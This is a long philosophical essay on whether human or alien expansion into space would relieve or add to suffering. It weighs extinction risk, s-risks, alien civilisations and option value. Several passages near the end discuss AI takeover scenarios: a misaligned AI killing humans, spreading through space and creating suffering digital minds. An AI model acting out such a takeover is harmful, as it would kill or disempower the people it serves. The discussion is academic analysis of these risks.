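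"Altruistic" spending here serves aims parallel to ours and "anti-altruistic" spending serves opposed ones. Most of a civilisation's resources might go to neither. Of the rest, 40/41 are altruistic and 1/41 anti-altruistic. The expected relief is 0.20 × 0.25 × 40/41, or 4.9 per cent of what those resources could achieve. The expected new harm is 1/41, or 2.4 per cent, so the expected relief is twice as large (Brauner and Grosse-Holz round the figures to 5 and 2.5 per cent).

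If the ratio is k to 1 instead, relief divided by new harm is 0.20 × 0.25 × k, or 0.05k. Relief equals new harm when k is 20. One critic accepts the other factors but argues that k should be at most 10, which would make new harm at least twice as large as relief. The critic argues that surviving civilisations are likely to be biased towards more life, so they could "help" an alien species by multiplying it, and so multiply its suffering.

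Neither ratio rests on data, and they differ partly because it is unclear how to count people who mean well but increase suffering. Suppose that of 41 units of resources, 40 go to well-meant projects and 1 to cruelty. If 3 of the 40 go to projects that increase suffering as efficiently as the cruelty does, the effective ratio is 37 to 4, or about 9 to 1. Slightly less than 1 of the 40 going to such projects would be enough to lower the ratio to the break-even point of 20 to 1. So even someone who agrees that kindness is 40 times as common as cruelty should accept the positive result only if well-meaning people rarely make things worse.

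The other factors matter just as much, since the break-even ratio is 1 divided by the product of the first two. Besides alien animals, the 20 per cent includes the chance that we come to care about fundamental physics, or about something nobody has thought of yet. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the value to come from discoveries of that last kind. Someone who counted only animals and gave them a 5 per cent chance would need a ratio of 80 to 1. With the original 20 per cent, 10 to 1 would be enough if half of the altruistic resources went to relief when there was something to relieve.

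The assumption of equal efficiency is doubtful too. If a unit of resources could create ten times as much suffering as it could relieve, the break-even ratio would rise from 20 to 200. This might be the case if sadists could build minds designed for agony, while rescuers had to find animals and manage ecosystems. But a few self-copying probes could in principle relieve suffering across a whole planet for millions of years, so rescue may be more efficient.

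The estimate looks too favourable for two further reasons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves call it an upper bound, because the rescuers might run out of suffering to relieve before they had spent their 25 per cent. The estimate also leaves out suffering that the civilisation creates as a side effect, for example in digital workers. At 40 to 1, relief exceeds deliberate harm by only 2.4 per cent of what the altruistic and anti-altruistic resources could achieve. If the civilisation spent nine times as much on everything else, and each unit of that spending caused 0.3 per cent as much suffering as a unit spent on cruelty, the civilisation would cause more suffering than it relieved.

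### A one-in-a-million chance of a million Earths

In an example from the same critic, future people might use biotechnology to end the suffering of wild animals on Earth, which would be a reason to want humanity to survive. But if there is also a one-in-a-million chance that they spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth, or use as much energy simulating it, the expected increase is one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering.

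If each planet's wildlife lasts equally long, the most suffering that survivors could prevent on Earth is also one Earth's worth. The expected saving is that large only if they are certain to prevent all of it. If they have a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the expected saving is a tenth of an Earth's worth, and the expected harm is ten times as large.

By the same arithmetic, however, a one-in-a-million chance of relieving suffering on a million inhabited planets matters as much as relieving it on one Earth for certain. The example therefore shows that what people do in space matters far more than what they do about wild animals on Earth, but not whether they are more likely to spread wildlife or to rescue it. That depends on the considerations above, such as how rare animals are and how many people want to seed planets.

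Some people distrust any argument that relies on such small probabilities. Ćirković complains that once we take very unlikely scenarios seriously, we can easily reach the opposite conclusion to Torres's, for example by imagining a device whose rays make every sentient being in range peaceful. He finds this no sillier than a weapon that destroys galaxies. He mentions the "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk we can't avoid. That is traditionally the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, about one in 100 million per year. Over a century that is one in a million, the same as the chance in the wildlife example. But the test compares only probabilities, so it helps little when one harm is a million times larger than another.

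Spreading wildlife is far more plausible than a galaxy-destroying weapon. Scientists have already proposed seeding other planets, no law of physics seems to prevent it, and a million planets would be only a third of one per cent of the habitable ones in the Milky Way. The critic deliberately chose a low probability, one in a million. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected harm would equal that of a thousand Earths. That probability would not be too small to consider, though the risk would still have to be weighed against the chance of large rescues.

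*Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) also warns, crediting Magnus Vinding, that people who focus entirely on one terrible scenario overlook others that nobody has imagined. A civilisation that banned directed panspermia could still cause enormous suffering in some other way.

### Very large effects in either direction

Discussions of s-risks usually concentrate on how much suffering humanity might cause. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* argues that a civilisation able to cause suffering on a vast scale could probably also prevent it on a vast scale. Other civilisations would otherwise cause much of the suffering it could prevent. According to the essay, the expected suffering caused is probably greater than the expected suffering prevented, and humanity could prevent much less if it will always be alone in the region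 it can reach.

It compares civilisations with individual people. The average person adds to the suffering of animals by eating meat, but some people greatly reduce it by campaigning for animals, and a few increase it by being cruel to them. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular person. In the same way, expansion could increase suffering on average even if some civilisations reduced it enormously.

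One test of how far the worst outcomes dominate is whether the worst 1 per cent account for more than half of all expected suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* summarises Tobias Baumann's conclusion that the worst cases may well dominate, but that it is unclear by how much.

Small changes in the chances of extreme outcomes can decide whether expansion would be expected to relieve more suffering than it caused. Suppose, with invented figures, that expansion has a 5 per cent chance of relieving 800 units of suffering, a 5 per cent chance of causing 1,000, and a 90 per cent chance of causing 1. The expected balance is 40 − 50 − 0.9, or −10.9 units. If one percentage point of probability moves from the worst outcome to the best, the balance becomes 48 − 40 − 0.9, or +7.1. The most likely outcome contributes less than one unit in both cases.

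## What other civilisations would do with the same resources

If humans never leave the solar system, other civilisations may settle the galaxies that humans would have settled. Human extinction would then change only who uses those resources, and human survival would reduce suffering only if the other civilisations would treat sentient beings worse than humans would. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a position that MacAskill thought in 2023 someone could reasonably hold. It holds that if humans died out, there would be a 90 per cent chance that another technological species would evolve and a 90 per cent chance that aliens would settle the star systems humans would have settled. If any such species also expanded, and the two chances were independent, those stars would stay empty in only 1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1).

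Ord replied that humanity is more likely to be alone in the affectable universe, though he considers neighbours quite possible. If humanity is alone, and nothing else on Earth ever builds spaceships, only humans or their descendants could help the hatchlings on the turtles' planet.

*The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (Buhler, 2023) gives another reason to compare humans with other civilisations. If humans spread through space, they will probably meet other civilisations, and whether the two sides cooperate or fight depends partly on what each wants. Buhler thinks working out what aliens value is no harder than modelling how they spread, which several researchers have already tried.

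### When humans would meet an expanding civilisation

Hanson, Martin and colleagues present the best-known of these models in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call a civilisation loud, or "grabby", if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it controls, and quiet otherwise. The model has only three parameters, which describe how the chance of a loud civilisation appearing rises over time, how common such civilisations are, and how fast they expand.

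The rise over time depends on "hard steps", evolutionary changes so unlikely that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If life has to pass n of them, its chance of having done so by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth's history gives a rough idea of n. On the rare planets where life passes every hard step in time, the steps tend to divide the habitable period into n + 1 equal gaps, including the one after the last step. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, with about 1.1 billion left for complex life. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 3.9. Using the first gap instead, the roughly 0.4 billion years before life appeared, gives n = 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle estimate.

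If n = 6, a civilisation is 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to have appeared in a given region by the time the universe is twice its present age as by now. Humans therefore look early. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Their explanation is that if loud civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising, any civilisation that sees no others must have appeared early.

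We see no such civilisations, which suggests that they expand quickly. A slow one would be visible long before it arrived, but the light of a very fast one travels only a little ahead of its ships, so most places from which astronomers could see it already belong to it. Hanson and colleagues conclude that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and would meet our descendants in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the larger number is less than 1 per cent of the galaxies that Ord counts as reachable, so on this model, if humanity were absent, its neighbours would fill the relatively small region it would have occupied.

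However, they would fill it late. In the model, we meet the neighbours halfway between the date we leave and the date they would have reached Earth if we had stayed at home. If we would meet them in 200 million years, they would otherwise reach Earth in about 400 million, and if we would meet them in 2 billion years, they would reach it in about 4 billion. The expansion of the universe makes both arrivals somewhat later. Long before the later date, Earth will have become uninhabitable for animals. The neighbours might get nearly all the matter and energy that humans would have used, but arrive too late to relieve most of the suffering that humans could have relieved.

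### Does our early arrival show that others are coming?

Critics of the model reject the inference from our earliness to loud aliens. A future takeover can't cause us to appear early, so it doesn't explain our earliness in the ordinary sense. At most, it makes our earliness less surprising. Suppose a thousand times as many civilisations will ever arise if nobody takes over the universe. A civilisation picked at random is then a thousand times less likely to be among the early ones without a takeover than with one, so learning that we are early multiplies the odds of a takeover by a thousand. But if those odds started at 1 in 100,000, they are still only 1 in 100.

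The critics see no good way to set the starting odds of a takeover. We would have to judge them knowing physics and cosmology but not when or where we live, and nobody has ever been in that position. The critics also compare the argument to the Doomsday argument, which infers that humanity will die out soon because otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all the humans who will ever live. Many people think that reasoning must be flawed.

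They also show that the same kind of reasoning can give the opposite answer. If loud civilisations take over, nearly all intelligent beings who ever exist will belong to one and will live much later than we do. Our existing early and outside any such civilisation would then be evidence against a takeover. The result depends on whether we compare ourselves with other young civilisations or with all intelligent beings.

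The critics also doubt the model's assumptions about aliens, which are that civilisations appear according to the power law, expand fast, last indefinitely, change what they control and suppress newcomers. Like the five conditions for reducing suffering, these assumptions are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Intergalactic travel may be impossible, or advanced weapons may destroy every civilisation that might attempt it. Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that only peaceful societies last long enough to settle a galaxy. If so, neighbouring civilisations may be less warlike than we might fear, though a society that is peaceful towards its equals can still ignore animals.

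The assumption that expanders change what they control is especially doubtful. Building collectors around a star takes time, and probes could instead run on nuclear fuel gathered from planets. A civilisation that expected to meet others might also want to coexist with them, and might avoid stripping star systems because this would look like a threat. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) concludes that visible galaxy-wide civilisations are rare or absent, but that machines could still be spreading unseen. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes might be too subtle for us to notice, in which case we could not infer from the empty sky how fast aliens expand.

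### Riché's estimate of 84 per cent

Maxime Riché's best guess is that if humanity never became a spacefaring civilisation, other civilisations would claim at least 84 per cent of the resources it would have used. Riché discussed this estimate in March 2025 at an online debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*.

Riché reused two older models. In a 2019 model by Lukas Finnveden, humans get about 5 per cent of the universe they could reach. If humans did not exist, 36 per cent of that share would go unused and other civilisations would take the remaining 64 per cent, which Riché treats as a cautious estimate. The figure of 84 per cent comes from simulations that Tristan Cook published in 2022, in which civilisations appear over time and take whatever they reach first.

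Both figures are averages over possible universes, some crowded and some almost empty, and they depend on how much weight each universe gets. Riché weights a universe by its importance for our decisions as well as by its probability. Judging that importance requires a decision theory. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects count. Under evidential decision theory, what the action indicates about others also counts, including exact copies of us who may exist elsewhere in a very large universe and will choose as we do.

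An invented example shows how much it matters whether we count copies of ourselves. Suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the empty kind, humans would get 100 units of resources, and nobody would take them if humans didn't. In the crowded kind, humans would get 1 unit, and neighbours would take all of it if humans didn't. If we weight each universe by the resources humans alone would get, the crowded one has 1/101 of the total weight, so others would claim about 1 per cent of our resources on average. But if the crowded universe contains a thousand times as many civilisations, it may also contain a thousand times as many copies of us. In that case, the copies' choices together affect 1,000 units, against 100 in the empty universe, and the average rises to 1,000/1,100, or about 91 per cent.

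Riché accepts that the claim is mostly wrong under causal decision theory. The 84 per cent is therefore not the probability that aliens exist, and someone who cares only about what their own actions cause should use a much lower figure. Someone who also counts the choices of their copies still has to trust the models of how civilisations appear and spread, which are based on a single known case.

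Riché says the estimate would be too low if another intelligent species evolved on Earth after humans died out, since the planet may stay habitable for another one to two billion years. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, though, finds it plausible that evolution would not produce a culture like ours again. Riché also says the estimate would be too high if resources decay before others arrive. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody collects the light, so a civilisation that arrives two billion years later gets less from the same galaxy.

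### Do civilisations that reach space resemble each other?

Riché also proposes that other spacefaring civilisations would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as humanity would. Riché starts from the mediocrity principle, which assumes that we are typical until we have evidence otherwise. Riché thinks we know so little about how a civilisation's origins affect its distant future that only very strong evidence of a difference should change our minds.

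The other part of the case is that the road to space may be narrow. Riché describes a series of races, each with few winners:

1. Some kinds of chemistry produce life sooner and more often than others, and carbon and water probably do best.
2. Only some planets let complex life evolve quickly.
3. One species comes to dominate its planet. It is probably social, lives on land, has a large brain and can grip things.
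4. Some regions and countries industrialise first, helped by geography and economic freedom.
5. A few companies, and then a few people within them, shape the first superintelligent AI systems.

The people who matter most on Earth might number about ten if control of AI is concentrated, or 10,000 if it is not. Their counterparts in other civilisations would have won similar competitions, so they might be ambitious, technically able and good at teamwork. Evolution would also have given their ancestors feelings similar to ours, such as pleasure in food and pain from injury.

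We can infer more from these constraints about how a civilisation gets to space than about how it treats beings that have no power. Human societies with similar technology and market economies have made different laws about cages for hens. If societies this similar can treat animals differently, aliens who resemble us in ambition and intelligence might differ from us far more. The races could even select for traits that lead to neglect, though humans would have those traits too.

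Civilisations may also differ in their effects even when we cannot predict how. Suppose each civilisation is equally likely to relieve 10 units of suffering or to cause 12. Humans and a neighbouring alien civilisation then have the same expected effect, an increase of 1 unit, but their actual effects could differ by 22 units.

Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, rejected the similarity claim in the debate. He said he has at least some control over what humans do in the future, and can steer it towards the outcomes he judges best, but has no control over aliens. Riché answered that the claim concerns the value we should expect from each civilisation, not how much anyone can change it. John did not accept that he had misunderstood, and asked whether letting a misaligned AI loose would be much the same as letting other civilisations take over. Riché said it would be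 worse, because aliens, like humans, have some chance of aligning their AI systems with good values, whereas a misaligned AI is by definition one whose alignment has failed.

John's point is a good reason to try to improve the human future, but it is weaker evidence that humans would do better than aliens. Alien civilisations presumably have reformers too, and our expectations of an average civilisation should already account for them. Humans have an advantage only if their reformers are more numerous, more effective or closer to our values than reformers elsewhere.

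MacAskill raised a different problem. If people today could raise the value of humanity's future above V or let it fall below V, which of these values should we assign to aliens? Choosing V seems arbitrary. He prefers to ask how our prospects compare with those of a random civilisation, and thinks we could reasonably conclude that ours are quite a bit better or worse. Riché replied that the problem is small as long as our actions barely change the expected value, and grows only when we can predict their effects much better, as people choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI might.

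### Would others be worse by our standards?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect humans to do better than aliens by the standard of what we would want after reflection. In a passage quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, they argue that these wishes probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain. Our descendants would share more of both than aliens would. Any advanced civilisation will have powerful tools for getting what it wants, so we should prefer those tools to belong to the civilisation whose wishes are closest to ours.

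This is a reason to expect a difference in our favour, but we can't tell from it how large the difference is. Like their argument about future humans, it is weaker for people with strongly suffering-focused views, whose values may be nearly as far from the average human's as from the average alien's.

Tomasik suspects that other species would be less compassionate than humans, because humans value compassion highly and a random species probably values something else more. He thinks bonobos in our place might have built a kinder civilisation than ours, while chimpanzees or killer whales might have built a much crueller one. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any species able to colonise space must have learned to cooperate, and so might be more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that such a species could instead have kept order through dictatorship, or through loyalty that extends only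 to members of the group.

Tomasik's point about simulations counts in favour of aliens, since the minds they simulate are less likely to be sentient. Aliens with no interest in anything we value would tend to create less happiness than humans, but possibly less suffering too. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might therefore consider such aliens worse than humans, while someone who gives priority to reducing suffering might consider them better. Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, notes that humans have extended moral concern from their tribe to strangers and partly to animals, but have also built factory farms, committed genocides and shown an unusual degree of planned aggression for a primate. Because we have only one species to look at, DiGiovanni doubts that the arguments on either side are robust.

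### How much worse they would have to be

Someone who thinks human expansion would do more harm than good might still want humans to survive, if the alternative were worse. DiGiovanni states the condition for this. Let H be the harm that human expansion would do, x the number of times worse expansion by others would be, and p the chance that others come if humans die out. If humans survive, the harm is H. If they don't, the expected harm is p × xH. Survival is better only if

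H < p × xH, which means x > 1/p.

If the chance that others would come (p) is 0.5, they would have to be more than twice as harmful as humans (x > 2) for human survival to reduce expected suffering. Suppose human expansion would add 100 units of suffering. Equally harmful others would add 50 on average, because half the time they would never come, so human survival would make things worse. If they were three times as harmful, they would add 150 on average, and human survival would be better.

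An expected share of resources can take the place of p, as long as harm is proportional to the resources used:

| Expected share that others would claim | How many times worse they must be, per unit of resources |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | More than 10 |
| 0.50 | More than 2 |
| 0.64 | More than 1.56 |
| 0.84 | More than 1.19 |

With Riché's figure of 84 per cent, others would have to be only about a fifth worse than humans for human survival to reduce suffering, but this lower threshold depends on evidential decision theory. With the 1 per cent from the example of the two universes, others would have to be more than a hundred times worse.

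Riché's claim that others would take a high share makes the condition easier to meet. But if civilisations also produce similar value, as Riché claims, x is about 1, which is never enough unless others would take everything. If the share is 0.84 and x is 1, others would cause 84 units of suffering in our absence and humans would cause 100, so human expansion would add 16. Likewise, someone who thinks human expansion would do 100 units of good should count only 16 of them as a benefit of survival.

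The condition leaves out what happens when civilisations meet. Human survival would add another power to the region, and Tomasik warns that more competitors could lead to dangerous outcomes. If conflict with neighbours added 20 per cent to the harm of human expansion, survival would be better only if 1.2H < p × xH. With p at 0.5, others would have to be more than 2.4 times as bad. Peaceful trade with kinder neighbours would lower the threshold.

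DiGiovanni thinks the evidence does not robustly support believing that x is greater than 1/p. The condition also favours survival slightly too much when p is only the chance that others come, because they might evolve millions or billions of years later and would then reach fewer galaxies. Riché's share already partly accounts for this.

### What Earth's untreated suffering shows

To a civilisation elsewhere, Earth is like the turtles' planet. Animals have lived and died painfully here for about 600 million years, and as far as anyone can tell, no visitor has tried to help them. Perhaps nobody is near enough, or others cannot see us, do not care, or refrain on principle.

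The model of Hanson and colleagues suggests that no other civilisation is near us. On its middle assumptions, quiet civilisations would have to outnumber loud ones by more than 10,000 to 1 before we should expect even one other to have existed in our galaxy. The ratio would have to exceed 10 million to 1 before we should expect one to be active there now, assuming that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. If no other civilisation is near, we can't infer from the lack of help whether civilisations tend to be kind.

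Distance also limits which civilisations could have learned of animals on Earth and reached us by now. If rescuers live d light years away, set out only after seeing signs of animals here, and travel at half the speed of light, the light takes d years to reach them and their ships take another 2d years to arrive. The total, 3d, must be less than the roughly 600 million years that animals have existed, so the rescuers must live within 200 million light years. That region contains about two in a million of the galaxies Ord counts as reachable, or some 36,000. The fact that no one has relieved suffering on Earth is therefore no evidence about whether such rescuers exist further away. Civilisations that send probes everywhere without waiting for a sign could have reached us from greater distances.

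Only some kinds of indifference fit the evidence. An indifferent civilisation that wanted resources would probably have used the Sun or the planets, which nobody has done, but one that stayed at home would have left them alone. *what can we say about the cosmic host* lists several reasons capable civilisations might stay at home. They might be dormant, waiting billions of years for the universe to cool so that their computers run more efficiently. They might be building ever smaller and denser machines instead of expanding, or hiding from enemies. None of these reasons would lead a civilisation to help animals on other planets, even if it had the means.

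The zoo hypothesis holds that other civilisations might be here, or close by, and deliberately avoid contact. Hanson and colleagues exclude it by assumption, so their results aren't evidence against it. Some writers imagine civilisations that spread quietly, let life evolve in their territory, and step in only when a newcomer threatens to rival them. These civilisations might want to learn from young ones, or might think that contact would destroy valuable diversity by making all civilisations alike.

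Respect for another civilisation's freedom is a poor explanation for leaving fish and turtles to suffer, since Earth had no civilisation for nearly all of those 600 million years. The observers would have to value undisturbed evolution itself more than preventing all the pain it involves, much like the civilisation that reveres wild nature and leaves the turtles' planet alone. If they are here, they have the capability and quite possibly the control to help, but do not care enough about suffering to act.

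How much we should infer about civilisations in general therefore depends on how likely it is that one is near enough to have helped by now. Suppose it is equally likely that 80 per cent or only 20 per cent of capable civilisations would help animals on a planet like Earth. If one is certainly near enough, the absence of help lowers the probability of the 80 per cent view from 50 to 20 per cent. If there is an even chance that one is near enough, the probability falls to 40 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, it falls only to 49.8 per cent.

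Even these figures may be too pessimistic about other civilisations. Rescuers who had redesigned Earth's animals 300 million years ago would probably have prevented humans from evolving, so no humans would be here to notice the help. Only people on planets where evolution ran its course can ask why their planet was left alone. It is unclear how far this weakens the evidence, because the answer depends on the same disputed kind of reasoning as the argument from our early arrival.

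Bostrom thinks that humanity is most likely not alone in existence as a whole. *AI creation and the cosmic host* (2024) uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale, including beings in other universes and any who might be simulating ours. Most civilisations in so large a cosmos could never send a ship here. Simulators, if they exist, would not be limited by distance and could presumably end suffering on Earth whenever they liked.

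Finding an alien artefact in the solar system would be far more informative than further argument. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a proposal by Davies and Wagner to search images of the Moon for such artefacts. A probe that had been watching Earth for millions of years would show that somebody was near enough to know about the animals. Its makers might still have lacked the means to help from so far away, but if the probe could copy itself and build machines, the remaining explanations would be that they didn't care or that they chose not to interfere.

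## What the answers imply for work on the long-term future

People today can't choose what alien civilisations do, but they can affect whether humanity survives, what it comes to value and who controls its technology. The best use of their limited money and time depends on whether a capable civilisation would relieve more suffering than it caused. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, adds that measures against one risk may increase another. For example, a project that helps humanity survive also preserves the chance that humanity will one day cause vast suffering.

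### Four kinds of work under two moral views

Extinction risk reduction includes better defences against engineered pandemics. S-risk prevention tries to avert the worst outcomes, for example by designing AI systems so that neither a mistake nor a threat leads them to create minds in agony. People who work on values try to persuade others to take the suffering of animals and digital minds seriously. The fourth kind of work is AI alignment.

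The table compares these kinds of work in a world where capable civilisations tend to relieve more suffering than they cause, and in one where they tend to add to it. It leaves out side effects and how hard each kind of work is.

| Work | Symmetric view, they relieve suffering | Symmetric view, they add to it | Suffering-focused view, they relieve suffering | Suffering-focused view, they add to it |
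|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk reduction | Very valuable | Valuable only if happiness outweighs the added suffering | Valuable | Harmful |
| S-risk prevention | Valuable as insurance | Valuable | Valuable as insurance | Usually the top priority |
| Improving values | Valuable if it also leads to more happiness | Very valuable | Valuable if it extends relief to more beings | Very valuable if the change lasts |
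| AI alignment | Very valuable | Valuable if humans would do better than the AI | Valuable | Valuable only if the AI would add even more suffering |

In an invented example, a future run by humans contains 100 units of happiness and adds 40 units of suffering. A future run by a misaligned AI contains no happiness and adds 30 units of suffering, and an empty future contains neither. If happiness and suffering count equally, preventing extinction (replacing the empty future with the human one) gains 60 units, and alignment (replacing the AI's future with the human one) gains 90. If only suffering counts, preventing extinction loses 40 units and alignment loses 10. If humans would instead relieve 20 units of suffering, preventing extinction gains 20 units and alignment gains 50, even when only suffering counts. Alignment comes out 30 units ahead each time because the AI would add 30 units of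 suffering.

Some people would want humanity to survive in all four cases. Fanciullo describes the philosopher Johann Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like great works of art and the wonders of nature, and that anyone who values it properly will want it to last. People who hold this view have a reason to prevent extinction even if survival adds to suffering, but they still have to decide how much suffering humanity's survival could justify.

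### Leaving the decision to wiser descendants

Someone who can't tell whether humanity would relieve suffering or add to it could try to keep humanity alive and let descendants who know more decide whether to settle space. Those descendants could decide against it if they concluded that it would do more harm than good. Extinction would remove that choice. Bostrom and MacAskill have both given the benefit of keeping the choice open, called option value, as a reason to prevent extinction.

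Option value is usually high when people don't know whether they will need something and can't get it back once it is lost. Humanity seems to meet both conditions. But Rozendal (2019), in the thesis *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, points out that an option is worth little to someone who can't or won't use it. In the section *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, Rozendal argues that our descendants could use the option only if they were both able and motivated to change course. Such people would be wise, powerful and well coordinated, so their future would probably be good anyway. The futures we have most reason to fear are those in which people are powerful but unwise or uncoordinated, and those people would not choose well.

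Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same reply. They add that our descendants would need to make sure that no group set out to settle space, despite strong economic incentives to do so. A little progress towards these conditions is not enough, because the option has value only if our descendants do stay at home.

Their earlier example of good and indifferent actors also covers a second moral view, which values creating good things too. We are equally likely to adopt either view after careful reflection, and either kind of actor is equally likely to control the future. Good actors share whichever view we would adopt. The made-up values of settling space are:

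| Our view after reflection | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing bad things | −100 | −10, or 0 if they stay at home |
| Also values creating good things | −5 | 100 |

If all four combinations are equally likely, settling space has an expected value of (−100 − 10 − 5 + 100)/4, or −3.75. Letting good actors stay at home when they think it best raises this to −1.25, a gain of 2.5 units. The worst combination alone contributes a loss of 25 units, which this option does not reduce.

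Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled a future whose value had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units. Option value came to 0.07. If the future's value follows a bell curve centred on zero, descendants who prevented every bad future and no good one would add about 0.22, roughly three times as much.

Option value is higher for people whose doubts are mainly moral, because they can hope that better-informed descendants will find out whether a suffering-focused view is correct. People who fear that those descendants won't care about suffering have no reason to leave the decision to them. Option value also falls once settlers have left, because a civilisation that changes its mind can't easily recall them from thousands of light years away.

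### When others would take our place

Preventing extinction also matters less if other civilisations would use the resources that humans left behind. Riché estimates how much less by multiplying the share of humanity's resources that others would claim (0.84, from models of how civilisations spread) by the value they would produce from each unit of resources relative to humans (0.90, a deliberately cautious guess). The product is 0.756. On these figures, about three quarters of the value of human expansion would exist without humans, so preventing extinction is worth only about a quarter of what it would be worth if space otherwise stayed empty.

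The value of alignment does not fall in the same way, because a misaligned AI that spreads takes resources that other civilisations might have used well. Riché shows this with a simple model of three outcomes:

- An aligned civilisation from Earth settles space, which has a value of 1.
- A misaligned AI settles space, which has a value of 0.
- Nobody from Earth settles space, and other civilisations produce 75 per cent of the value that a spacefaring civilisation from Earth would have produced on average.

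In the more optimistic version, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of aligning its AI and then certainly settles space. If it fails, there is an even chance that the AI spreads. Earth therefore produces a spacefaring civilisation in 75 per cent of cases. Two thirds of these civilisations are aligned, so their average value is 0.67. If nobody replaces us, that is what we gain by turning a future without a civilisation from Earth into one with such a civilisation. If others replace us, they produce 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.50, and the gain falls to 0.17. Riché compares three kinds of work on this basis, assuming that the same effort shifts the relevant probabilities by the same amount:

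| Aim of the work | Gain if nobody replaces us | Gain if others provide 75 per cent of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Make a spacefaring civilisation from Earth more likely | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Make such a civilisation more likely to be aligned | 1 | 1 |
| Stop a misaligned AI from spreading | 0 | 0.50 |

Riché also speculates that some safety work could do harm. Researchers might stop an early misaligned AI that is strong enough to destroy humanity but too weak to spread through space. If humanity then builds a stronger misaligned AI, that AI may take resources that other civilisations would have used better. Riché thinks such effects are unlikely to make the work harmful overall.

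The discount depends on the 84 per cent figure, which in turn depends on counting the choices of our exact copies elsewhere. If we didn't count those choices, the share might be closer to the 1 per cent in the example of the two universes, and preventing extinction would keep nearly all its value.

People may also have less reason to avoid risk if other civilisations would replace us. According to *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, when humans are the only beings that matter, their extinction would do much more harm than any improvement in their lives could do good, so it is often worth accepting a lower expected value to reduce risk. If others would take our place, the loss is smaller, and ambitious but risky plans are easier to justify. This assumes the others would do some good. If they would do serious harm, being replaced by them could be worse than leaving space empty.

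### Why a misaligned AI differs from a pandemic

A pandemic that killed every human would leave most animals alive and space uncolonised. A misaligned AI could also kill everyone, but it could then colonise space itself, and its aims would determine how much suffering there was.

AI takeover and human extinction are also separate events. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25 per cent if AI takes over. An AI might spare people because it cared about them slightly, or because some other power would reward it for doing so. What the AI did with the resources would matter much more for the animals on other planets than whether some humans survived on Earth.

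A misaligned AI might also fail to survive the disaster it caused. Riché points out that destroying humanity takes less capability than destroying humanity and then surviving without people. If AI systems can do most intellectual work before robots can do most manual work, an AI could kill the people who keep its power stations running. Space would then stay as empty as it would if a pandemic had wiped out humanity.

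If the AI did spread, it might create huge numbers of digital minds as tools and not care whether they suffered. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people with nearly any moral view would prefer settlers with values derived from human ones. They therefore expect even the people most sceptical about preventing extinction to favour stopping misaligned AI from causing it. They quote Lukas Gloor, who considers most work on extinction risk unpromising for people who mainly want to avoid very bad outcomes, but makes an exception for AI alignment.

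DiGiovanni disagrees and tentatively expects a misaligned AI to cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Human settlers might want wildlife, simulated history and large populations, all of which could involve suffering, while an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would not have these aims. But the AI might still run many sentient programs, so it's unclear whether humans or the AI would cause more suffering. If DiGiovanni is right, successful alignment would increase suffering unless people also improved the values that the AI serves.

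Partial success at aligning an AI with human goals could be worse than either complete success or complete failure, because an AI that slightly misunderstood the goal of creating happy minds might create suffering ones. People who hold suffering-focused views therefore have reason to favour alignment work that guards against such near misses over work that only brings an AI's goals closer to human ones.

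### Surviving or flourishing

MacAskill argues that making the future better if humanity survives may be as important as making sure that it survives. He calls these two aims Flourishing and Surviving. He measures Surviving as the probability that we avoid a catastrophe this century that would destroy nearly all of the future's value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

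Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a future with survivors would on average be 10 per cent as good as it could be. These figures are close to MacAskill's views. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making any future with survivors as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the average value of a future with survivors from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

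The ratio of 36 compares complete solutions, and nobody expects to solve either problem completely. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that work on Flourishing may be less tractable, meaning the same effort may achieve less. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of importance. One participant in the online debate hosted by Tremlett similarly suggested that preventing extinction is more tractable because more people support it, but that work on values is more neglected.

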